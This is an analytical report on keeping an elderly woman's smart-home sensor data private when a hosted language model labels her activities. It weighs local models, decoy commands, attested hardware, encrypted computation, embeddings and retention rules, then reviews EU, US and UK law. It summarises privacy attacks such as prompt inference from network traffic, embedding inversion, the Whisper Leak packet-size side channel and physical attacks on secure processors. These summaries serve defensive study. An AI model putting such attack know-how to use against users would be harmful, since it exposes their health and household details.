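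The hub's design can limit this. It could delete each description after a few minutes, keep only the alerts, and record each time somebody opens the history. The daughter can learn that the front door is open at night without knowing how Ruth spent the afternoon. But an administrator could switch these limits off, so they work best when somebody else can also see the settings.

### What a neighbour can receive

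Wireless sensors and phones send signals through walls no matter where the language model runs. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* tests what these signals reveal to someone who can write simple scripts but has no training in security or machine learning. The researchers used three Raspberry Pis to record three weeks of traffic in a five-room flat with ten to twelve wireless devices. They placed the receivers in the flat's living room rather than a neighbour's, and a wall between two homes might block more of the signal.

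The researchers didn't decrypt anything. Many devices broadcast an address that identifies their manufacturer, and some broadcast their exact model. Traffic volume showed when somebody was using the television, laptop or phone. The researchers estimated the direction of each device by comparing signal strengths at the three receivers, and were right for four of the six fixed devices outside the living room. A busy laptop with a phone near it suggested work, and two unfamiliar phones on the network revealed the overnight guests. The most damaging leak came during installation, when the devices' phone apps sent the household's Wi-Fi password in plain text.

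Most of the useful signals came from phones, laptops and entertainment devices, so a neighbour might learn less about Ruth, who may have none of these. But if a motion sensor transmits only when somebody moves, a neighbour who detects the transmission can tell that somebody moved. The sensor could transmit at fixed intervals whether or not anything had happened, but this would shorten its battery life. Using cables would solve the problem for devices that never move.

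A local model can also leak information when it uses the web. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes an attack that infers a user's prompt from the websites a locally run research assistant visits. Running one invented task alongside each real one made the inferred prompts less accurate but did not stop the attack. A family that asks a local assistant about dementia care may still reveal the subject to its internet provider if the assistant searches the web for an answer.

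### Removing names and facts

The simplest way to protect text that leaves the home is to send less of it. ADL-LLM recognised activities without being given anybody's name, age or diagnosis, and Ruth's service could probably do the same. Her paragraph would then describe somebody in a one-bedroom flat who got up at 2:11 a.m., spent 49 seconds in the hall and left the front door open.

Software can also look for personal details and replace them. *Anti-adversarial Learning* (2025) tested such a filter, called PromptObfus, on a standard collection of short texts. An attack aimed at personal information never succeeded, but another that tried to guess the words the filter had hidden succeeded 30% of the time.

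A filter that removes every mention of a private fact can still leave clues to it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that answer routine messages for a user, such as a hotel's question about a booking. Each assistant could read notes about the user, some of which pointed to a private fact such as diabetes, pregnancy or debt. The researchers told the assistants to protect privacy, then asked another language model to guess the fact from their replies. An assistant that never mentioned diabetes might still request an unsweetened drink and a fridge for medication.

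| Assistant | Replies that stated the private fact | Replies that let the reader guess it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The reader had three guesses, and the researchers counted a leak if any of five replies to the same message gave the fact away, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. They also subtracted the correct guesses the reader made when the assistant had no private notes. This control makes the result much more convincing, and it was missing when GPT-4 described plausible days from a leaked sensor file.

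Most of the clues in *InferPriv* were unnecessary, and a more careful assistant could have left them out. A monitoring service can't leave out the revealing behaviour, because that is what it has to recognise. If Ruth starts using the bathroom three times a night, no filter can hide this from a provider whose model has to label the visits.

A filter can still make the visits harder to connect. The earlier calculation needed a week of Ruth's nights to reveal an infection. If the device maker sends all its customers' windows through one account, in mixed order and without names or customer numbers, the provider receives thousands of separate two-minute scenes and can't easily tell which belong to the same person. Few customers will have exactly the same rooms and sensors, so the prompt's description of the flat could still link the scenes unless the maker uses standard descriptions, such as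 "a hall with a front door". The maker would still see everything, but this measure costs almost nothing and probably protects Ruth better than deleting her name does.

### Hiding a command among invented ones

HomeLLaMA, the assistant that consults a hosted model only when the user rejects its own plan, adds decoys to the filter. It runs a Llama model with eight billion parameters that Xinyu Huang and colleagues trained on 14,000 examples written with GPT-4's help. A module called PrivShield prepares the requests that leave the home, as *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* explains:

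1. The local model removes personal details from the command and rewrites it in a plain, formal style, so that the user's way of speaking doesn't give it away.
2. It invents *N* unrelated household commands, such as "Tidy up the kitchen" or "Let the guests in".
3. PrivShield shuffles the commands, notes which one is real and asks the hosted model for a plan for each.
4. It keeps the plan for the real command, and the local model adapts this to the devices in the home.

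The researchers scored the local model's own plans on 100 commands by taking the number of right devices in a plan, subtracting the wrong ones, and dividing by the number of devices in the plan. A plan with six right devices and two wrong ones scores (6 − 2) / 8, or 0.5. HomeLLaMA averaged 0.51 to 0.55, so about three-quarters of the devices it chose were right. It scored about the same as an assistant built on GPT-3.5 and lower than those built on GPT-4. The score ignores devices that a plan leaves out, so a plan with only the most obvious device can score well.

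To test the decoys, the researchers showed GPT-4 each mixture and asked it to pick out the real command. Each mixture had 2, 4, 9 or 19 decoys, and the test ran for 25 rounds so that GPT-4 could learn the user's habits. A later version of the paper adds an attack by a classifier trained on household commands. The researchers report that PrivShield reduced the success rate far below the 100% a provider achieves when it receives only the real command.

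That comparison makes decoys look better than they are, because an attacker who picks at random will sometimes be right. With *N* decoys, the chance is 1/(*N* + 1).

| Decoys | Success rate of a blind guess |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |

The paper shows the attack rates only in charts, so nobody can calculate exactly how far GPT-4 exceeded these figures. But it must have exceeded some of them, because attacks succeeded less often when a stronger local model had written the decoys. If GPT-4 had been guessing at random, the quality of the decoys would have made no difference.

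Older research on decoys is also discouraging. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) reports that four simple classifiers could tell real web searches from fake ones generated by the browser extension TrackMeNot with 72% to 84% accuracy. A household's decoys also have to suit the time and season, because a provider can safely assume that a command to water the garden at 11 p.m. in January is a decoy.

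A routine makes the real command much easier to find. Suppose someone asks for the same thing every night at ten, and PrivShield draws 19 new decoys each night from 1,000 possible commands. An average of 0.36 decoys from the first night will appear again on the second (19 × 19/1,000). The chance that any decoy appears on each of the first three nights is less than 1%, so the command common to all three is almost certainly the real one. *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services* (2026) calls this an intersection attack. PrivShield's rewriting offers little protection against it because the rewriting changes the command's words but not its meaning.

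Xinyu Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 did no better as their 25 rounds went on, but they used a varied set of test commands, so they did not test whether it would improve with one household's repeated habits.

The standard remedy is to reuse the same decoys whenever the user repeats a request, as *Location-of-interest vs. Current-location Privacy in Multi-hop Communication* (2026) recommends for people who hide a real location among false ones. The provider would then see all twenty commands repeated every night instead of only the real one, but it would still learn that somebody at home was awake and giving instructions at ten.

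HomeLLaMA also protects privacy by learning from use. Ten people used it for 25 days, and by their fiftieth conversation they had almost stopped sending requests to the hosted model. A command given every night would therefore soon be handled at home. In a separate online survey, 100 volunteers reported more confidence in HomeLLaMA's privacy than in a cloud assistant's, and a level close to that for a fully local assistant. These ratings show that people find the design reassuring, but the volunteers had no way to check whether it worked.

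Decoys would not suit Ruth's monitoring service, which runs continuously and sends 720 windows a day. *SharedRequest* (2026) notes that in the simplest designs, the cost rises with the number of decoys. With 19 decoys for every window, GPT-4o would cost about $122 a day instead of $6.12. The decoys would also have to be believable over time, showing 19 invented people who go to bed, get up and cook at sensible times. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes a test of a similar method on taxi drivers in San Francisco. Software hid each real movement among four false ones, but an attacker with the drivers' earlier records still identified 93% of them.

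Distorting the sensor readings doesn't solve the problem either. *Activity Recognition Protection for IoT Trigger-Action Platforms* describes making small changes to readings so that an outside company's classifier misidentifies what residents are doing. This makes sense if the company only has to switch on a heater, but Ruth's family is paying for the activity recognition that these changes are meant to prevent.

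### Attested hardware

Attested hardware lets the provider's server process readable text while keeping that text from the provider's staff. If Ruth's hub used it, the exchange would work like this:

1. When the server starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip.
2. The hub checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved software.
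3. If they match, the hub encrypts Ruth's paragraph so that only that processor can decrypt it.
4. The processor decrypts the paragraph in a protected area of memory, runs the model, encrypts the reply and deletes the text.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a strict version of this. An Apple device sends requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes that software so that outside researchers can inspect it. The servers have no remote login for staff and keep no user data after replying. Another company's relay hides the user's internet address, and Apple designed the system so that nobody can direct a chosen person's requests to a chosen server. If a spy had tampered with one server in a thousand, and requests were spread evenly, the spy would see on average fewer than one of Ruth's 720 windows a day.

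Google's Private AI Compute uses the same design on Google's own AI processors. The phone checks the servers before it sends anything, the servers check each other, and relays hide the user's IP address. NCC Group, an outside auditor, found that the timing of traffic through the relay could identify a user under some conditions. Google considered this a low risk because so many people use the system at once.

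The user still has to trust the chip's designer and the people who inspect the software. Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is free of mistakes.

The user must also trust anyone with physical access to the server. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign their fingerprints by watching the encrypted data pass. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary server look like a protected one. The researchers also broke protections on AMD processors and undermined those on Nvidia's AI chips. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester and colleagues, 2025) used a circuit board costing about $50 to defeat similar protections on older memory. Intel and AMD say their products were never meant to withstand such physical attacks.

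Attested hardware is vulnerable to someone with physical access to the server, and the company that a household wants to shut out owns the building. But that person would have to open a server, install a device and hide it from colleagues, which is much harder than looking up a customer out of curiosity. Attested hardware would have stopped the Ring employee who watched women's videos, since he had only a login. It would also leave no stored prompts for a court to demand. It is much weaker against a provider, or a government with access to the data centre, that is determined to get around it.

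These attacks did not involve Apple's own server chips. Apple is now extending its system to Google Cloud with NVIDIA, so the system's security will depend partly on other companies' hardware.

Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that Nvidia's version of this protection slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. Ruth can use it only if somebody offers it in a monitoring product. It also does nothing to reduce dependence, because a protected server can fail like any other, and a hub that correctly rejects an unapproved server will get no answer.

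### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. In one method, the hub splits each number into random parts that add up to it, and sends them to servers run by separate organisations. If Ruth spent 49 seconds in the hall, the hub might send 812 to one server, −340 to another and −423 to a third. None of these parts reveals anything about Ruth on its own. If each server doubles its part, the hub receives 1,624, −680 and −846, which add up to 98, double the original number.

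Adding and doubling are easy because each server can work alone. The servers have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each word. The household must also trust the organisations not to combine their parts. Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which computes directly on encrypted numbers. However, each calculation takes far more computation than it would on unencrypted numbers.

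In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on data split among three servers. Each token took about five minutes. At that speed, the two words "leaving home" would take about ten minutes, by which time Ruth could be several streets away. A reply with 100 tokens of reasoning would take more than eight hours, so the system would have to be about 250 times faster to finish it before the next two-minute window.

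*PUMA* is three years old, and both the methods and the hardware have improved since. Encrypted computation already works well for much smaller models, such as a simple activity classifier, but Ruth's hub could run a model that small without encryption. Encrypted computation is therefore useful only for models too large to run in the home, which are also the ones it slows down most.

### Sending embeddings instead of text

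A faster compromise is to convert the text at home into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and send only those. Engineers can adapt a hosted model to accept embeddings instead of words, and anyone who intercepted one would see only numbers.

Software can often turn embeddings back into text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding, compute the embedding of its guess and correct the guess until the two embeddings matched. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. A provider normally has to know which encoder the home uses, so it could use the same method on the embedding of Ruth's summary.

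Splitting the language model between the home and the provider has a similar weakness. The home runs the first part of the model and sends the resulting numbers to the provider's server, which runs the rest. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports an attack that recovered prompts from these numbers with 84% accuracy. Adding a little random noise made no difference. At its strongest setting, the paper's defence scrambled nearly all identifying content but made the model's answers substantially less useful.

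Some systems disguise the embeddings with a fixed secret transformation. This resembles a code in which each symbol always stands for the same word, and codebreakers have solved such codes for centuries by studying which symbols occur together. *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack* (2026) describes software that does this automatically. The attacker needs only the disguised embeddings, the model's list of word pieces and a large body of public text. Household prompts could be unusually easy to break, because they repeat the same few sentences about the same few rooms hundreds of times a day.

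Stronger noise does help. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) sends noisy embeddings of medical descriptions, and attempts to reconstruct the text scored below 0.25 on ROUGE-L. This metric measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a reconstruction can score low and still reveal sensitive information. If an attacker recovered only "Ruth", "83", "alone" and "dementia" from a forty-word paragraph, the score would be about 0.18. The paper therefore also tests whether attackers can deduce details such as age and symptoms, which is the more useful test for a household.

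The tests also differ in what the attacker knows. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) assumes an honest-but-curious provider that has the model and knows how the data is disguised. Any method should protect a household's data against such a provider, since the provider will usually have helped to build the method.

### What the size and timing of replies reveal

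Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the model's provider, but it doesn't hide how much data passes or when. Hosted models often send a reply a few words at a time, so an internet service provider or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network could see a series of encrypted packets of different sizes.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained classifiers to recognise the topic of a prompt from these packets alone, and tested them on 28 language models. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations they find with the share of their alarms that are correct. They often remained precise when there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. This is difficult because a classifier that wrongly flagged just 1% of the unrelated conversations would raise about 100 false alarms for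 every conversation on the target topic.

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an earlier attack in which Weiss and colleagues worked out the length of each token from packet sizes and in many cases reconstructed the reply, not just its topic. Providers can defend against such attacks by adding random padding to the packets or sending tokens in groups, two of the defences collected in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. According to TechNadu's *LLM Side-Channel Attack ‘Whisper Leak’ Exposes Encrypted Communications*, Microsoft and OpenAI had introduced fixes, while some other companies had not.

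An observer gains little by learning the topic of Ruth's prompts, because it never changes. But the length of the answer can reveal her activity. "Leaving home" has 12 characters and "using the bathroom" has 18, and encryption normally preserves that difference. The service can prevent this by requesting the whole reply at once and having the model answer with a single letter that stands for the activity. It would also have to drop the written reasoning, because its length varies too.

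The timing of requests can reveal just as much. If a service saves money by skipping quiet windows, it contacts the provider only when Ruth moves, so anyone who can see the traffic can tell when she gets up. Windows of 25 readings also reveal her activity, because they close faster when she is more active. Ruth's service sends a window every two minutes whether or not she moves, which costs more but keeps the timing from revealing her activity. Attested hardware and encrypted computation don't remove the need for a fixed schedule, because neither changes when the hub makes a request.

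### The options compared

The table assumes that each system works as its designers intend and that Ruth's hub keeps its simple door rule as a fallback. The daily prices are the earlier estimates for her 720 windows.

| Option | Who could still learn about Ruth | What an outage of the hosted service stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | Whoever controls or steals the hub; a neighbour, from radio signals | Nothing | About $0.70 to $2.70 a day for a home computer |
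| Local model, with decoys for hard requests | Also the provider, from the timing of requests and from any it sees repeatedly | Help with hard requests | The home computer, plus *N* + 1 hosted plans for each request |
| Computing on encrypted data | The organisations running the servers, if they combine their parts | All recognition beyond the door rule | Minutes per token in 2023 |
| Attested hardware | Anyone who tampers with the server; the chip's designer, if the design is flawed | All recognition beyond the door rule | Less than 7% slower, but rarely on sale for homes |
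| Embeddings sent to a hosted model | The provider, if it turns them back into text | All recognition beyond the door rule | Less accurate answers if the noise is strong enough to help |
| Filtered text from a shared account | The device maker, in full; the provider, in scenes without a name | All recognition beyond the door rule | Almost nothing beyond the hosted model's $6.12 a day |
| Full text sent to a hosted model | The device maker and the provider, in full | All recognition beyond the door rule | $6.12 a day with GPT-4o |

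## Legal duties and policy options

Ruth's monitoring company could leave her name and diagnosis out of the prompt at almost no cost, but her daughter can't check whether it does. The law where Ruth lives determines what the company must do without being asked.

### The GDPR and the chain of companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, assigns duties according to who makes the decisions. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor acts on the controller's instructions. If Ruth lived in Lyon, her monitoring company would be a controller, because it decided to watch for night-time departures, wrote the prompt and picked the model. OpenAI would be its processor while labelling the windows. The two companies would need a contract requiring OpenAI to follow the monitoring company's instructions, and OpenAI would need permission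 to use subcontractors.

OpenAI's abuse log is harder to classify because OpenAI scans it partly for its own purposes. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which applies a law with the same roles, gives a similar example in *How do we ensure accountability in IoT products?* In that example, a supplier that also uses a device's data to improve its own service needs its own legal basis for that use. If OpenAI is a controller for the log, it must have its own legal basis for the log and answer Ruth's requests to see or delete what it holds.

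The GDPR exempts purely household activity, which probably includes a hobbyist's use of motion sensors in the living room. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the exemption doesn't cover a camera that films the street. It also never covers the companies that supply the system. barnoldlaw (2020) quotes a paper that raises the question of whether a homeowner who sets up a smart home could become a joint controller.

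Health data gets stricter protection. "Early-stage dementia" plainly qualifies, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that data can also qualify if somebody could deduce a sensitive fact from it. The ICO also considers what the data is used for, according to Lewis Silkin's *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026). A step count alone is unlikely to be health data, but it becomes so when an insurer uses it to set premiums. Deleting the diagnosis from Ruth's prompt is therefore worthwhile, but a service that monitors for signs of dementia would still be processing health data.

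The GDPR also limits companies to the data they need for their purpose, and requires them to build that limit into the product. ADL-LLM labelled activities without names, ages or diagnoses, so a company that sends all three would struggle to defend the practice. What the design duty requires depends partly on cost and the available technology, so it should become stricter as local models improve. If a $1,000 computer labelled Ruth's nights as well as a hosted model did, a regulator could reasonably ask why any text leaves the flat. No regulator seems to have made this argument about a household language model, and the evidence on activity recognition is probably still too mixed for it to succeed.

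Sending the text to the United States needs a further legal basis. Companies mostly use standard contractual clauses or the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which lets certified American companies receive European data. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Using a European server helps, but the transfer rules still apply if staff in America can open the logs.

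Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Part of this law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a narrower definition of personal data. That definition would have made it easier for a model provider to argue that windows of sensor data sent without names from a shared account were not personal data for the provider. The Court of Justice had accepted a version of this argument two months earlier, but it held that whoever collects the data must still tell the people it concerns who will receive it.

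The member states announced their negotiating position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. The position keeps the existing definition but would allow some use of sensitive data for training AI under new safeguards, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that this creates "massive loopholes". The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position at the time. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* points out that the present rules apply in full until the institutions agree on a text.

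### The Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of a connected product the right to obtain the data it generates and to have the maker send that data to another company. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to make the data accessible. Ruth's daughter could use these rights to change monitoring companies or to feed the readings to a local model. But the maker may provide access through its own server, so the Act doesn't guarantee that a sensor will work without one.

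The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products. Makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time. They will also have to protect essential functions against disruption, including after an attack.

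The Act covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, but only if the product's maker designed the software or is responsible for its design. A general-purpose model built by OpenAI may fall outside that definition, but the product's maker would still have to assess the risk of relying on it.

### American health and consumer law

If the flat were in Seattle, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the best-known American health-privacy law, probably wouldn't apply. HIPAA covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It doesn't cover a company that sells a monitoring kit directly to a daughter. HIPAA would apply to the same data if a hospital supplied the kit as part of Ruth's treatment, and the model provider would then have to accept contractual duties to protect it.

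Washington State closed much of this gap with its My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024. The Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect more data than the requested service requires, and separate consent to share it. Sending data to a processor under contract doesn't count as sharing. People can sue over violations. The Act protects anyone whose health data a company collects in the state, which would include Ruth's neighbour. Nevada has a similar law, but it doesn't give people the right to sue. Most states have nothing as specific.

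The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act in any state against companies that deceive customers or treat them unfairly. In May 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, and of keeping some transcripts after parents asked for them to be deleted. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, less than 0.01% of its sales that year. Ring, Amazon's home camera subsidiary, agreed in a separate case to pay $5.8 million, which went to customer refunds. It also agreed to delete any models and algorithms it had derived from videos its staff had reviewed unlawfully, which ordinary deletion settings don't do.

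The FTC has since tightened its rules. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with an amended children's privacy rule, which bans keeping children's data indefinitely and requires separate parental consent for disclosures that aren't integral to the service. A 2024 amendment to another rule clarified that the makers of many health apps and devices not covered by HIPAA must notify customers of a breach, and that an unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach. The FTC does not appear to have brought a public case about household sensor text sent to a language model.

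### British guidance and telecare

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, with amendments. The ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) announced final guidance on smart products on 11 June. The guidance tells most makers to assess the risks to people's data before they process it. According to the ICO's *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services*, which drew 13 responses, the final version adds points on generative AI and more examples of embedded third-party services. In one of these examples, a company handles the same information as a processor for one purpose and a controller for another, which is close to OpenAI's position.

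England has no statute specifically for telecare. Councils arrange much of it, and suppliers can seek certification under an industry quality scheme, which is voluntary unless a contract requires it. A product-security law in force since April 2024 requires manufacturers of most connected products to publish how long they will provide security updates, but it doesn't set a minimum period.

### Local processing and offline operation

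None of these laws requires a household language model to run at home or creates a general duty to provide an offline mode, though some rules come close in particular cases.

Official European advice comes closest to requiring local processing for voiceprints, which identify a person by voice. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* in July 2021. The draft advised makers to store voiceprints on the user's device instead of a remote server, according to Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board issues draft guidance on virtual voice assistants*. This advice concerns the speaker's identity, so an assistant could follow it and still send every word to a hosted model.

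The most useful law on offline operation is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software and many connected services as part of the product. According to its introductory text, a court could find a product defective if it relies on an internet connection and fails to stay safe without one. A company that sells a fall alarm with no offline function would therefore have to defend that design after an injury. But a family can claim only after an injury has happened, and must link it to the missing alert. This may be difficult, even though the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence.

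If a maker gives its product a medical purpose, European device law requires suitable measures to reduce the risk from a single fault. The EU's AI Act mentions backup plans as a way to make high-risk systems robust. NautaDutilh reports that a June 2026 agreement delays the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028.

Britain already has a concrete rule of this kind for telephones. The communications regulator, Ofcom, expects companies to offer customers who depend on a landline some way of reaching the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut. Companies can choose whether to provide a battery or a mobile phone.

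### Whose consent counts

Ruth's daughter accepted the terms, but nearly all the data is about Ruth. In *How do we ensure our IoT products process information lawfully?*, the ICO says a company can't make consent a condition of a service if the service doesn't need the processing. If a local model could run Ruth's alarm equally well, the company could hardly claim that she freely consented to a hosted model when refusing meant having no alarm.

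A company can often rely on a legal basis other than consent. For example, the ICO recommends relying on the contract when a parent buys a GPS tracker for an eight-year-old, since the tracker can't work without location data. That example fits Ruth's case badly because the law refers to a contract with the person whose data it is, and Ruth signed nothing. Her company might instead rely on its legitimate interest in providing the alarm, but it would need a further justification for health data. A care provider bound by professional confidentiality may have one, but a consumer company with no clinicians will usually need explicit consent.

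Ruth's capacity to consent depends on the decision. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can decide for themselves and treats each decision separately. Ruth may know whether she wants a sensor in her bedroom but be unable to follow an explanation of abuse logs. If she can't make a decision, whoever makes it for her must consider less restrictive options and act in her best interests, not only to reassure her daughter.

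People may also forget what they consented to. *User Perception of Smart Home Surveillance Among Adults*, by Percy Campbell, Buchan and colleagues, reviewed 15 studies of people aged about 50 and over. In one, most participants forgot that sensors were recording their activities. People who have forgotten a sensor can't decide to withdraw consent, even if the company makes withdrawal easy. Repeated consent requests would be a poor remedy, because the ICO warns that they push people into agreeing. A card by the front door and a conversation at each family visit would probably work better for Ruth.

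The ICO admits that obtaining consent from people without accounts, such as visitors, may be difficult, and suggests letting a household create several accounts. In one of its examples, an app offers to set up a voice ID when a smart speaker detects a new voice. That might suit a flatmate, but a visiting neighbour is unlikely to create an account, and doing so would give the company more data about her. The EDPB's draft guidance offered visitors a simpler protection by telling makers to delete accidental recordings immediately after detecting them, according to CMS's *EDPB Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants*.

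If a company relies on consent, the ICO requires a parent's authorisation for children under 13. When a grandchild stays with Ruth, the account holder may not be the child's parent.

The person who installs a device may be someone the resident fears. Two respondents to the ICO's consultation raised domestic violence, and the ICO acknowledges the danger in its final guidance but declined to discuss it in detail. The ICO's *IoT citizen jury report* found that even well-meaning buyers struggle with the choices during setup and make them on other people's behalf.

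### What residents accept

In the studies that Percy Campbell and colleagues reviewed, participants found motion sensors the most acceptable devices, and many considered cameras and smart speakers invasive. Attitudes also varied with who would receive the data. Sixty people in a German survey did not accept commercial service providers as recipients. In one British study, older adults were willing to share data with family or health workers. In another, participants preferred health workers to relatives.

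One Dutch participant enjoyed standing in her hallway, which kept setting off the alarm and alerting staff, a problem Ruth might recognise. The participant removed the system from her home because of concerns about privacy and autonomy.

Long experience can make sensors seem ordinary. In *How do I compare to the other people?*, Caldeira, Nurain and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 older people who lived alone with motion sensors in every room during a two-and-a-half-year study. The participants didn't find the system intrusive, and they liked seeing evidence of an active life, such as time spent away from home. But they had volunteered, lived independently and could see their own data, whereas Ruth's service sends its results to her daughter.

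*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* studied how 18 regular ChatGPT users reacted to a total of 215 deductions that a language model made from their own chats. The users were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one deduction uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to use it. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's company using such deductions, but much less comfortable with advertisers or other companies' apps using them.

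This is only weak support for hosting, because these users had chosen ChatGPT and typed the messages themselves. Ruth may never have heard of the model provider, which to her is one of the other companies. The review's literature search ended in October 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its studies can't show how older people would feel about having a language model process data about their movements. The results do suggest that a consent request should name the recipient and the purpose, since a person who accepts a sensor may still object to who receives its data.

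### Fallbacks for safety functions

A law could require any product sold as a safety alarm to keep a basic alarm working without its hosted model, and to warn a named person when it can't keep that alarm working. Ruth's door rule would meet the first requirement on a very cheap hub. This option would give supporters of home-only processing the reliability they want but not the privacy, and Amazon and Google could still host everything else.

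Makers could try to avoid the duties that apply to alarms by printing "not for emergency use" on the box. Legislators could prevent this by judging the product by its advertising. A company whose website shows a daughter receiving a call at night would then be treated as selling an alarm. Under European medical-device law, promotional material is already used to determine a product's purpose.

Some functions have no good simple substitute. A door contact, for example, can't replace a system that recognises falls from sound. For those products, the law could require a prompt warning of the failure and a button that still calls for help, rather than a full fallback.

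### The model provider's name on the label

European and British law let a privacy notice describe recipients by category, such as "cloud service providers". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people who ask for their own data can normally learn the recipients' names, but by then the sensors are already installed. The ICO says consent requests must name other controllers that rely on the consent. This requirement does not cover processors, which model providers usually claim to be.

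A label could state the provider's name, how long the provider keeps prompts, and which functions work offline, but few shoppers would study it. A June 2026 ICO survey found that only one person in seven clearly understood how smart devices collect, use and share their data. A printed name would also go out of date quickly, since Alexa+ chooses among several models for each request.

A printed code that opens a dated online list would solve the second problem. American regulators designed a voluntary security label, the Cyber Trust Mark, around such a code. The low readership matters less because councils, journalists and consumer groups would compare the lists for everyone else. The British consumer group Which? (2025) already tests smart products this way, and most have scored below 50% on its privacy framework. Labels mainly support the case for hosted models, because providers' promises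 are hard to enforce when nobody knows who made them. They would also let makers of local products advertise that they have no provider to name.

### Retention limits for sensor prompts

Data protection law sets no fixed time limits for keeping personal information, as the ICO confirms in *How long should we keep personal information for?* In its example, a smart-speaker company trains its AI on customers' questions and deletes them when the account closes, unless the customer has chosen earlier deletion. Some people keep an account for decades, so the company could hold their questions for that long.

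A rule could require model providers to delete household sensor prompts within 24 hours and never train on them. This would shrink Ruth's log from about 21,600 windows to 720. One night's records would reveal far less about an infection than the week's records in the earlier example.

Anthropic keeps 30 days of logs for its strongest models because some attacks are visible only across many requests. If providers deleted sensor data sooner, attackers would label their prompts "sensor data". Providers could prevent this by limiting faster deletion to a restricted service that returns one label from a fixed list. A model that can answer only "sleeping", "leaving home" and a few similar labels is of little use for a cyberattack. The monitoring company could keep its own record of alerts to investigate any that failed.

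This option makes hosting safer and would protect the requests that leave a mixed system. A court could still order a provider to keep the data longer.

### Minimum support periods

The five-year support period in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers security updates but not the hosted model that makes the product useful. In the United States, buyers often can't find out how long even the updates will last. FTC staff checked the web pages of 184 smart products in 2024 and found no update period listed for nearly 89% of them.

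A stronger rule could require makers of monitoring products to keep the main functions working for five years and to give notice before changing the model. This would be expensive for some designs. At GPT-4o's price, processing Ruth's 720 daily windows for five years would cost about $11,000, so those makers would have to charge a subscription, send fewer windows or move recognition into the home. Moving recognition into the home would suit supporters of home-only processing, and also Dhekane and Ploetz if the maker used a classifier or compared embeddings.

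A bankrupt company can't keep this promise, however, and bankruptcy is when customers need it most, so part of the rule should apply at the time of sale. Makers could build in an interface for other companies' software and deposit the device's code with an independent body, which would release it if the maker closed. Somebody would still have to maintain that code, so this would work better for a popular alarm than for one with 300 customers.

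### Conditions in telecare contracts

Public bodies can act faster through what they buy than through legislation. If a council has 5,000 alarms that rely on a hosted model and broadband alone, and each is unavailable 1.2% of the time, as calculated earlier, then on average 60 residents have no working alerts at any moment. With a local model and a mobile connection, the average is about five.

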